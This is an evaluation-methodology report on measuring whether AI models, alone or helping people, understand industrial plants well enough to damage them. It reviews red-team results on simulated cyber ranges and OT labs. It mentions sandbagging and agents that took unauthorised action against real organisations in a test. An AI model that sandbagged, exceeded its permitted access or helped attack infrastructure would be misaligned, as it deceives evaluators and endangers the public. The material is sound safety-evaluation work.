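Giving the model access raises its success rate by 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%. If the model ends up in the same position whether it breaks in or the testers let it in, it must be breaking in about a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. That is a big assumption, because a model that breaks in may have used up much of its time and set off alarms, or it may have found useful documents. The 15-point difference therefore reflects more than hacking skill.

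Once the model has access, the briefing raises its score by 50 points. This is good evidence that the model lacked something the engineer knew, but it doesn't show whether the model could have worked that out from the plant's documents. The levels in between help test this. If full drawings alone had raised the score to 60 percent, a thief with the right files would have had most of what was needed. If they had left it at 25 percent, either the missing knowledge would be mostly in the engineer's head or the model would be bad at reading drawings.

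The model still fails in 30 percent of the runs with access and a briefing. Some of those failures will be mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. Others may happen because the model ignored advice, or because neither it nor the engineer knew something about the plant.

From the starting point of 5 percent, access alone multiplies success by 4 and the briefing alone multiplies it by 3.5. A model that had the briefing but still had to break in would have an expected success rate of 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5 percent. The briefing added 50 percentage points and access added 15, but the testers measured the briefing's effect after they had already solved the access problem, so these gains don't show that comprehension matters more than three times as much as access.

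The fairer comparison from earlier, adding 0.1 to each probability, gives nearly equal results. Raising the chance of breaking in to 0.35 lets the model succeed in 7 percent of runs, while instead raising the chance of success after that to 0.3 lets it succeed in 7.5 percent. The experiment is therefore consistent with hardly any difference between the two, even though it seems to show an overwhelming bottleneck in comprehension.

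The testers should therefore run the fourth condition, a briefing without access, and see whether the result is near 17.5 percent. If it were 30 percent, the briefing would also be helping the model to break in, perhaps by identifying which computers were worth reaching. None of these numbers measures how much the model would help a human attacker. Measuring that requires a trial with people.

### Damage by accident

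A model that tries every command may damage the plant without understanding the process. To control for this, a test can include a program that sends random commands, with the same access, number of commands and time as the model. The program's damage rate is an estimate of *b*, the chance of causing damage without comprehension. If random commands damaged the plant in 15 percent of runs, the 20 percent in the example would be much weaker evidence of comprehension.

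*Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences* (Chen, Poskitt and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison like this on two small, real water plants built for research. At the treatment plant, the researchers tried ten random combinations of pump and valve states for 20 minutes each, which pushed the readings into 5 of the study's 15 unsafe ranges. They then trained a program on records of normal operation to predict the readings, and had it search for commands that would reach a chosen unsafe range. It reached 13 of the 15.

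The paper concludes that most of these attacks are impossible to find by accident. The comparison slightly favors the trained program, though, because it got ten runs for each target while the random commands got ten runs in all. "Unsafe" meant that a reading had left the manufacturer's safe range, which is a warning of damage rather than evidence that damage occurred.

The result complicates the idea of process comprehension because the program learned enough about how the plant responds to be dangerous, though nobody taught it any engineering beyond the normal range of each sensor. An AI model might learn this too from the same records, so the testers should include a program like this one as a second baseline. Otherwise they may credit a language model with engineering insight when ordinary curve-fitting would have done as well.

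More demanding goals are harder to reach by luck. At the second plant, which distributes water, the goal was to cut off one customer without disturbing the others. Testing random options on the trained prediction model failed for all six customers, while a more systematic search succeeded for each of them.

Testers also have to define "random", because a weak random baseline can make any model look capable. When Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues fed arbitrary constants to the Tennessee Eastman plant, it usually shut down within hours. When the false values stayed within the plant's previously recorded range, it ran for about a day on average, counting runs that reached the three-day limit without a shutdown.

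### Memory and luck

The Tennessee Eastman plant is a poor choice for the main test because it is so well known. Researchers have published its description, code and typical faults many times, and an AI model has probably been trained on a lot of this material. A high score might reflect only recall of what was published about the plant.

Testers can check for memorisation by changing the plant's equipment sizes, rerouting a pipe or moving a safeguard, and seeing whether the model's answers change as they should. Pairs of plants that differ in one detail are especially useful. For example, the water tank from earlier floods in five minutes without an overflow pipe but never floods with an unblocked one. A model that has memorised what tanks usually do will give the same answer for both.

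A lower score on the altered plant does not prove that the model was relying on memory, because the alteration may have made the plant harder. Running the random commands on both versions and asking engineers to take the same exam would both help check this.

A test that uses several different plants is better still. Brown, Pham and colleagues (2025) warn in *ICS-SimLab* that developing security tools on a single simulated system biases the tools towards it. Their software builds simulated systems from configuration files, which makes variants easy to produce. Their three examples are a solar power grid, a bottling plant and a set of electronic devices.

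Models also give different answers to the same question. Kim sent each question twice, with identical settings and no new information, so that this variation would not be mistaken for an effect of the specialist's advice. In a plant test, small samples can easily mislead. With 20 runs per condition, the success rates of 5 and 20 percent in the worked example would mean one success and four. The 95 percent confidence intervals would be roughly 0 to 25 percent and 6 to 44 percent, so the apparent benefit of access might be due to chance. With 200 runs per condition, the intervals would narrow to about 2 to 9 percent and 15 to 26 percent.

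A model's score can also depend on how much computing the test allows. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that fails within one limit might have succeeded with a larger one, so testers should report the limit along with the score.

### Grading by engineers and by the simulator

A simulator can show that the pressure rose, but not whether the model's reasoning about the cause was correct. Process engineers should therefore also read that reasoning, without knowing which model wrote it or how much information it had. At least two engineers should mark each answer, because experts disagree, and the amount of disagreement limits how precise the scores can be.

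Engineers can also catch the simulator's mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz changed their plant's chemistry so that the reaction happens in a liquid at about 336 kelvin (63°C), whereas industry normally runs it in a gas at much higher temperatures. A model that knows the real chemistry might make a prediction that is correct for a real plant but wrong for this one, and an engineer would notice the discrepancy. The change also helps testers catch memorised answers, provided they tell the model about it.

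Engineers are expensive, so testers will want an AI model to do some of the marking. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with experts on hazard analyses from the car industry and found a high correlation, though the judge had reference answers, which surely helped. Vyas and Mercangöz give a reason for caution. Their agent, when it used the very small model Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 plant stops in 20 scenarios with no check on its actions. It had 15 when an AI judge approved or rejected its actions, and 7 when fixed rules did so instead.

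### How good does the simulator have to be?

Khan and colleagues compare ways of building an industrial cyber range. Real equipment is the most faithful, but it is so expensive that hardly anyone except governments can afford it at full scale. Software simulation is easy to rearrange but less faithful, especially where software flaws matter. That weakness is not very important in this test, where the physics matters much more, because the model starts with access and has no software flaws to exploit.

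Designers usually check a simulator's physics under normal operating conditions. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their controllers with small changes to set points and modest disturbances, such as cooling water 3 degrees warmer than usual, and the simulated plant responded plausibly. An attacker who wants to break equipment would push the plant far beyond such conditions.

Many simulators do not represent damage. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulator, like the Tennessee Eastman one, ends a run when the plant stops. It also counts a run as a stop if the software cannot solve the equations. This is reasonable in a study of keeping the plant running, but in a test of damage, a model could get credit just for making the equations too hard to solve.

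A useful test would need explicit rules for when a vessel bursts or a pump burns out, and process engineers would have to defend those rules. It would also have to record shutdown, damage and software failure separately. Even then, the result would apply only to those rules. Vyas and Mercangöz say they chose their interlocks for the benchmark and did not derive them from a formal hazard study, so finding a gap in those interlocks would not show that a model could find one in a professionally designed SIS.

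The documents in a simulation may also be more accurate than a real plant's, which go out of date. Vyas and Mercangöz generate their P&ID and chart of interlock actions from the simulator's definitions, and automated checks confirm that the chart matches the logic. Testers could add a few errors to the documents and see whether the model detects that the drawing and the readings disagree.

### Safer substitutes

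A good safety engineer needs much of this knowledge, so testers can measure it without asking anyone to attack anything. This also avoids the risk that a model will refuse to plan an attack and testers will mistake its refusal for ignorance.

| Task | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Damaging states and safeguards | Timing, and finding out what the signals mean |
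| Fault diagnosis | The meaning of signals and how faults spread | Choosing an action and predicting its effect |
| Fault recovery | How the plant responds, and how to stay clear of its limits | Causing damage on purpose, and deceiving operators |
| Direct attack | Potentially all five parts | Nothing essential, but the results may be dangerous |

Hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong and what would prevent it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant section by section and consider what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt this on a portable drinking-water unit, a less familiar example than the usual chemical plants.

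Wu and colleagues tested nine leading models with 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. The models often described plausible hazards but were bad at assigning the official risk class, so a test should not award marks for plausible writing alone. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Many errors came from misjudging controllability, meaning whether the driver or someone else could still avoid the harm. An attacker has a similar problem in anticipating how operators will respond, though a driver has seconds to react and a control room may have an hour.

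Models do better at fault diagnosis. In Kim's test on the Tennessee Eastman plant, they chose among six possible conditions, so guessing would score about 17 percent. They averaged 64.67 percent alone and 77.43 percent with the specialist program's advice, but the program alone scored 83.33 percent. Kim told them what each variable meant and which faults were possible, so the test gives little evidence of whether they could work out an unknown plant. The models may also have remembered some of the answers.

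Fault recovery is the test most like an attack, because the model has to act and then deal with the results. Without an agent, 18 of Vyas and Mercangöz's 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three small models and checks on their actions, the number fell to between 5 and 8. In four scenarios, no single action they examined could have saved the plant, which left little room for improvement. But software helped the models a lot by detecting abnormal readings, diagnosing the fault and looking up the relevant equipment. This is roughly the condition with full drawings and a briefing. Without runs that remove this help, it is unclear how much the models themselves understood.

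Skill at these tasks does not automatically carry over to sabotage, as Krotofil's cookie factory exercise suggested. An operator wants to restore normal conditions, which the documents describe well, but nobody has written about the conditions an attacker wants to reach. A model could therefore be excellent at recovery but poor at finding ways to cause damage. The reverse is less likely, since a model that cannot predict what a valve does will struggle with both.

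Testers could check how well safer tasks, such as fault recovery, substitute for damage tasks by giving both to a range of models. If fault-recovery scores predicted damage scores, testers could use the safer task most of the time. They would have to control for general ability, because stronger models tend to do better on all tasks, so even a French grammar test might predict damage scores.

### Validity and harmful material

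The most realistic test would give a model a copy of a real plant and an expert's account of the plant's weaknesses, then have it do its best to wreck the copy. That would also produce a tested plan for wrecking a real plant. The expert's account would be dangerous even before the test began, and records of successful runs could help train other models.

An invented plant removes most of this danger. The test is worth doing because attackers have to understand each site separately, and for the same reason its results are hard to reuse against a real plant. This protection is weaker for equipment that thousands of sites share, as Aurora showed, so an invented plant should not contain an accurate model of a common machine with a known weakness. However, leaving such machines out may exclude the cases where AI help would matter most.

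The simulated plant should also have no connection to the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents with access to the open internet took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The simulation does not need the internet, but without it a model cannot look things up as a real attacker would, so the testers can supply an offline library of textbooks and manuals.

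Most of the work could then be public, including the invented plants, the exams on the five parts and the recovery tasks. Direct attacks would be a small, closed part, used mainly to check whether the public scores predict success in those attacks. The testers would publish success rates for each level of information but keep the briefings and successful runs private. Outsiders would have to take some of the grading on trust, unless the testers let a few independent process engineers see the closed material.

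## How can a study measure whether AI gives people this understanding?

A model's success rate when it works alone is a poor guide to how much it would help a person. It can understate that help, because people supply things the model lacks. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40 people looked for security weaknesses in a test network, half of them with an AI coding tool. When the researchers let the same tool work by itself, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, but it could still have saved its users hours of reading and scripting.

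The solo score can also be too high, because evaluators give a model suitable tools and precise instructions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer about a relief valve is wrong. People can reject good advice, as Kim's models did with the specialist program's corrections. Tests of agents working alone, such as *PLCBench* (2026), therefore can't replace a study with people.

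*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and the models alone. A study of industrial plant knowledge needs the same four results. If novices with AI do worse than the model alone, they are failing to use its full ability, and if they do better, they are adding something of their own.

### Who takes part, and what they do

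A suitable trial would recruit novices, hackers with no plant experience, and process engineers with no hacking experience. Researchers would randomly assign people within each group to use either an AI model and web search or web search alone. Everyone would work on the same fictional plant, with the same documents and working access to its controls.

The task should be a safety exercise like the hazard analysis described earlier. Participants could work out which of several faults would get past the plant's safeguards and break equipment, and when. Process engineers would mark the answers without knowing who had used AI.

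| Background | What these people lack | What a gain from AI would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Plant knowledge and hacking skill | The model can guide a beginner through an unfamiliar plant |
| Hackers | Plant knowledge | The model supplies some of the missing process comprehension |
| Process engineers | Hacking skill, which this task does not require | The model helps in some other way, such as by searching the documents faster |

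The hackers' results matter most for testing whether process comprehension is the bottleneck, and the engineers serve as a comparison group. If the engineers gain as much from AI as the hackers do, the model may simply be good at helping anyone work through a lot of documents. To find out whether AI can also enable engineers to break into a system, the researchers would need a second version of the study in which participants have to do so.

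Evidence from ordinary hacking conflicts on who gains most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports on a competition in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled ones did worse, but teams were not assigned AI at random, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by the research institute RAND, found that on the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points but technical participants' rate by only 5.

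The group without AI needs web search because a real attacker would have it. If that group had no help at all, almost any model would look dangerous. Search engines now include AI-written summaries, so the researchers would have to block those for this group.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such studies, warns that people in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools at home. A bonus for success makes this more tempting, but without one, participants may not try as hard as a determined attacker would. Supervised sessions on the researchers' computers would help, provided participants cannot take the plant's documents home.

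Some studies need fewer people because each person works both with and without AI. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of repairing insecure software, each participant solved two problems by hand and two with AI, with web access throughout. This design is difficult to use in a plant study because someone who learns how interlocks work from an AI model one day will still know it the next day, when working without the model. Using a different plant each day would reduce this effect but not remove it.

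### Uplift and the expertise gap

Uplift is the difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

A second measure compares that gain with the distance between novices and experts:

share of the gap closed = (aided novice − unaided novice) ÷ (expert − unaided novice)

In a hypothetical study, 5 percent of unaided novices, 15 percent of AI-aided novices and 60 percent of experts succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, which closes 10 ÷ 55, or about 18 percent, of the gap between unaided novices and experts. Reporting that AI tripled the novices' success rate would be equally correct but would sound far more alarming.

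*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term partly because the word does not specify which quantity a study estimated. Ratios are particularly easy to misread. A tripling could mean a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 30 to 90 percent, which are very different risks, so a report should give the success rates both with and without AI.

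The share of the gap closed has its own weakness, because it depends on who counts as an expert. For this trial, the experts should be people with experience of both plants and attacks, working without AI. Few such people exist. If 20 took the test and 12 succeeded, their true success rate could plausibly lie between about 36 and 81 percent. The share closed would then be between 32 percent, at the lowest expert rate, and 13 percent, at the highest, even if the two novice rates were known exactly. The share can also exceed 100 percent if aided novices beat the experts.

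### How many people?

Researchers commonly plan a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it is real. They also commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For success rates of 5 and 15 percent, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137

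The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. The term in brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.10 is the difference to detect. Other versions of the formula give slightly higher answers, so about 140 per group is a reasonable target.

Testing three backgrounds, each with and without AI, requires six groups and 840 people, not counting the experts. If success rates are similar, showing that hackers gain 10 percentage points more from AI than engineers do would require about twice as many people in each group, because that comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two.

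Recruiting the hackers would be difficult. *Building an Open Source Operational Technology Pentesting Platform* (2026) describes four free training events on industrial security in south-west England, which drew 46 people in total, and a competition in Bristol, which drew 42. All these attendees would fill less than a third of the 280 places for hackers, and some would know too much about plants to qualify.

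A study needs fewer people if it grades participants on a scale instead of recording only a pass or fail. If AI raised the average mark by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, about 63 people per group would give the same statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for several well-defined measurements at key points in a task. In a plant trial, these could be separate marks for the five parts of process comprehension, so researchers could also see what kind of knowledge the AI had supplied.

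### A precedent from biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial much like this in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half could use both the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

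Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial was too small to narrow that range because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough.

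The partial results were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the task of growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. The researchers later added an analysis of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but the researchers would not have had it if they had recorded only who finished.

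Anyone planning an industrial trial should run a good-sized pilot first, because the experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. An industrial trial might also find a larger effect, because an intruder in a control system works at a screen. Laboratory work requires manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube videos as more helpful than any AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including one in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. Understanding an industrial plant from its drawings and readings seems closer to those tasks than to growing cells, though the attacker would still lack the engineers' hands-on experience.

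Hong and colleagues' trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These models are now old, so the trial's result is not an estimate of how much the models of December 2026 could help a novice.

### No trial on industrial systems

There appears to be no published randomised trial of whether AI helps people understand or attack an industrial plant. DNV's *Hacking competition points to AI potential in industrial cyber security* describes an exercise about an attack on the Port of Rotterdam, in which AI specialists with no security experience competed against five other teams. A single team's result isn't enough to separate the effect of the AI from the talent of the people using it.

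The closest trial is by Aguirre and colleagues, which the UK's AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted ordinary hacking challenges, half of them with AI. Most of the gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI helping them get started.

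RAND published these fairly reassuring results in May 2026, but its follow-up four weeks later made them look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself, with two of Anthropic's newer models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than 20 dollars. The researchers used simple instructions with no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

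The follow-up did not measure uplift, because no novices took part. But the prompts were so basic that novices with the same tool would very likely fail less often than they did with the chatbots. Both the models and the software around them had changed, so the follow-up can't show which mattered more. This makes little difference for judging risk, since attackers can have both.

### False reassurance

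A trial can underestimate how much even a current model helps if participants use it badly. Everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A novice who never shows the model the P&ID will learn less about the plant than a more practised user would. Refusals have a similar effect, since an attacker may have a model that does not refuse. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times.

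The model could also do worse in a test than in real use, however skilled its users are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this sandbagging and allows testers who cannot overcome it to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

Short trials can mislead in either direction. They may understate what AI adds, because a persistent attacker might get much more out of an AI model in six months than a volunteer does in a day. RAND's participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, while Krotofil spent almost a year and a half on one simulated chemical plant. Short trials may also overstate what AI adds, because it may only speed up learning that people would have managed anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. If a trial ended during such a head start, researchers could mistake it for a lasting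 advantage. Recording success over time, as Hong and colleagues did, helps to tell the two apart.

The results will still go out of date, so researchers could keep the plant and the marking scheme private and repeat the trial with each important new model. Each repeat would need a new group without AI, even a small one, because new recruits may differ from earlier ones. Between trials, researchers could run the newest agents alone on the same tasks, as RAND did. A sudden jump in the agents' score would be a good reason to stop relying on the last human result.

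### What a result would justify

If the trial found the invented rates of 5 and 15 percent among hackers, with 140 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift would be roughly 3 to 17 percentage points. That would be good evidence that this model helped people like these to understand this plant in the time they had. In the earlier chain of invented probabilities, raising comprehension from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the chance of damage from 6 in a thousand to 18 in a thousand. That calculation assumes that access, control and execution stay the same and that the exercise resembles a real plant, so the result would not show that attacks on plants will triple. It would also be weak evidence about states, which can hire their own engineers.

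Researchers could conclude even less from finding no difference. If 5 percent of each group succeeded, the interval for the difference would run from about -5 to +5 percentage points. That would rule out a large uplift, but AI might still have doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 percent.

AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds, and a trial of this kind would fit their biology thresholds better than their cyber ones. OpenAI's framework rates a model High for biology if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A trial with human participants is a natural way to test that. The High level for cybersecurity instead covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. The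 Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that develops previously unknown exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or that devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

Neither cyber level depends on physical damage. OpenAI mentions attacks on industrial systems as a possible consequence of the Critical level, but a model can reach that level without understanding how industrial processes work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed the Astra model there because it could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step".

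OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* comes closer to process comprehension, describing High as including meaningful help with "industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". Under that reading, a large uplift among hackers in a plant trial could count towards High. If the model were already at Critical, this result would not change its level, but it could change which requests the company blocks.

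Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Neither Anthropic's change log for versions 3.1 to 3.3 nor the list of policy changes in its August *Risk Report* (2026) mentions a cyber threshold. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but Anthropic has no equivalent for help to people who want to damage an industrial plant.

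OpenAI may change its wording, since *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the company will revise the framework to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. Under the 2025 thresholds, a model that taught hackers how a refinery fails could stay below High if it could not find software flaws or run an operation by itself.

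## What have tests of AI on industrial systems shown so far?

AI agents have completed an attack on a simulated industrial network, drawn up attack plans for industrial sites and moved real equipment in a laboratory. But none of the reported scores shows that a model understood a plant well enough to break it on purpose.

An agent could move equipment or write a convincing plan without being able to cause a chosen damaging state. In the water tank example, this time without an overflow pipe, an agent might start the pump because it understood the tank, or because the pump was the first device that accepted a command. An agent might also describe how to flood the room, but its plan may depend on a misread level or overlook an alarm. To cause the flood deliberately, an agent would have to work out that running the pump will flood the room in about five minutes, and then flood it.

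### Finishing an attack on a simulated network

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the Cooling Tower range, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version's failure is not evidence of how well it understood the plant, because it got stuck on ordinary computers.

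AISI told the models to attack and gave them a foothold in the network. It counted a run as a success if the model reached the end of the range.

The later success on Cooling Tower is hard to interpret because the same checkpoint also improved on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. That improvement must have come from better hacking or better persistence, which might also be all the model needed to finish Cooling Tower.

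AISI's posts give one score for the whole Cooling Tower range, a 30 percent completion rate, which could reflect very different abilities at the industrial part. If the checkpoint got through the IT sections in 60 percent of attempts, as often as it finished the company network, then it completed the industrial part in half of the attempts that reached it. If it got through the IT sections in only 30 percent of attempts, then it completed the industrial part every time it got there. The overall rate is also uncertain because there were only ten attempts, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

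Even a perfect score on the industrial part would not show whether a model has the process comprehension needed to cause physical damage. AISI describes its ranges as tests of multi-step cyberattacks, and neither post mentions physical damage or addresses whether the model could predict how a process would respond. The task may have required working out what some signals stood for, or only recognising a controller and sending it a command. The model did not have to account for what operators would notice, because AISI included no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts.

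Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used a setup closer to a real plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, in summer 2025 they had Claude Sonnet 4, now an old AI model, emulate cyberattacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA.

The purpose was to help defenders. Security teams re-enact a known attack, or a known group's usual methods, to see whether their defences would detect it, then change the defences and run the attack again. Preparing each re-enactment by hand is slow, so the researchers built a scaffold, software that turned ordinary English instructions into chains of actions and included ready-made tools for acting on computer networks. PNNL estimates that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks.

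If "multiple weeks" means two 40-hour working weeks, Claude was about 27 times as fast, but this is an estimate without a comparison group. Anthropic gives no success rate and does not say whether the three hours include any of the time PNNL spent building the tools. That time matters more to an attacker who wants to damage one plant than to a laboratory that can spread it over many re-enactments.

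The exercise is even weaker evidence about plant knowledge. Someone who re-enacts an attack starts with an account of what the attackers did, so the instructions may already contain much of the thinking about the plant. In Anthropic's one example of resourcefulness, a tool for getting round a Windows security feature failed and Claude found another known way to do it, which had nothing to do with water. The published account shows none of the five parts of process comprehension, although the plant model could presumably have tested several of them.

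Anthropic supplied the model, wrote the account, and uses the exercise to argue for more partnerships with government laboratories. PNNL, which made the estimate, has less commercial interest in Claude, but it would also want its project to look worthwhile.

It would help to know how much of the result came from the tools. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, tested 18 models on an office network and found that supporting software can make a large difference in ordinary hacking. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 out of 100 by itself and Claude Mythos scored 80, but with supporting software, a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos. The US Department of Energy has a tool called Stormbreaker that lets a tester change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. Using it on the water plant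 could show whether Claude would have managed with general-purpose tools, and how much it depended on what the researchers had already worked out.

### Plans on paper

The largest set of results comes from Frenos, a cybersecurity company that tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about potential targets and had to plan the steps to achieve a specific objective.

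Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Another three, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among models with downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 percent.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. If Frenos divided the attempts equally among the models, each made 252, and a score of 90 percent would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same target are not independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but it would have to be far larger to account for the gap.

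Three leading models did worse than a model with downloadable weights, which is strange. They may have been worse at planning. They may also have refused some requests, in which case their scores measure their safeguards as much as their knowledge. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison or check it against other tests. There is a good reason to withhold the names, though, since attackers could use a public ranking to choose a model.

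Sabin does not explain how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded, so it is unclear what the 90 percent measures. A grader might compare the plan with a list of expected steps, ask an engineer whether it would work, or run it on a simulator. Only the simulator would reveal that a plan had overlooked an overflow pipe missing from the documents.

Small mistakes also accumulate in a long plan. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 95 percent chance of being right, the whole plan has only about a 60 percent chance of being right. A human attacker could correct some mistakes along the way, but the attackers who most need a model's plan are the least likely to notice them.

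Planning could test most of process comprehension. A good plan for damaging a plant requires knowing what the signals mean, which state would cause damage and how to get past the safeguards. It also requires timing, which a written plan can easily leave vague. But if the objective were to take control of an operator's screen, a model could write an excellent plan without knowing what the plant makes. The results do not show which of these abilities the three best models had.

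Sabin's headline goes further than the study, which compared ten models for one report and so can show that some are better than others, but not how fast AI is improving. The tests may also understate what the models can do. Harry Thomas, the chief technology officer of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers used a relatively simple setup and that a more capable one could have helped the models. Frenos benefits if infrastructure companies take the threat seriously, but Thomas's point agrees with what Booz Allen found about supporting software.

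### Equipment that moved

In Booz Allen's October 2026 tests, AI models moved physical equipment rather than only producing plans. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios in the firm's isolated industrial laboratory. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

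Retellings already differ on what the 16 minutes cover. In Townsend's account, they cover the route from the edge of the network to the control network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, gives a similar time for both breaching the control networks and manipulating the equipment. Both times are short, so the difference may hardly matter to a defender, but it matters a good deal for measuring process comprehension, because in Townsend's version the AI spent most of the time crossing a network.

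Moving real equipment is a significant result because it shows, as a written plan cannot, that the models could carry an attack through to the devices with commands that worked on hardware. In the chain of probabilities used earlier, it is evidence that control is getting easier as well as access.

But moving industrial equipment does not necessarily damage it. Operators routinely open valves and start pumps without breaking them, and the attackers at the Norwegian dam opened a valve without doing any harm. To damage a machine, the models would have had to push it into a state it could not withstand while its safeguards were working. The perfect score and the 16 minutes do not show that the models chose such a state or knew what it was.

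Booz Allen's finding that the agents could handle unfamiliar systems is the best evidence from these tests on the first part of process comprehension, which is knowing what each signal stands for. An agent that moves a particular machine in a system it has not seen before must have matched a command to that machine. It could have done so by reading labels and logic, or by sending commands and watching what moved. Trial and error is practical in a laboratory, but in a refinery with thousands of points it would be slow, and the operators would probably notice.

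A system can also be unfamiliar in its layout while using familiar products. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* describes laboratories that replicate real-world equipment and software, and the manuals for such products are often public. Other evidence suggests that models know a fair amount about industrial products:

- An AI agent from Alias Robotics, a security company, finished in the top ten of a 2025 contest run by Dragos, according to Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025*. The contest involved industrial protocols, controllers and operator screens.
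- Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack PLCs that water utilities use.
- During a real intrusion at a water utility, Claude recognised an industrial management system without prior industrial context, as Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes.

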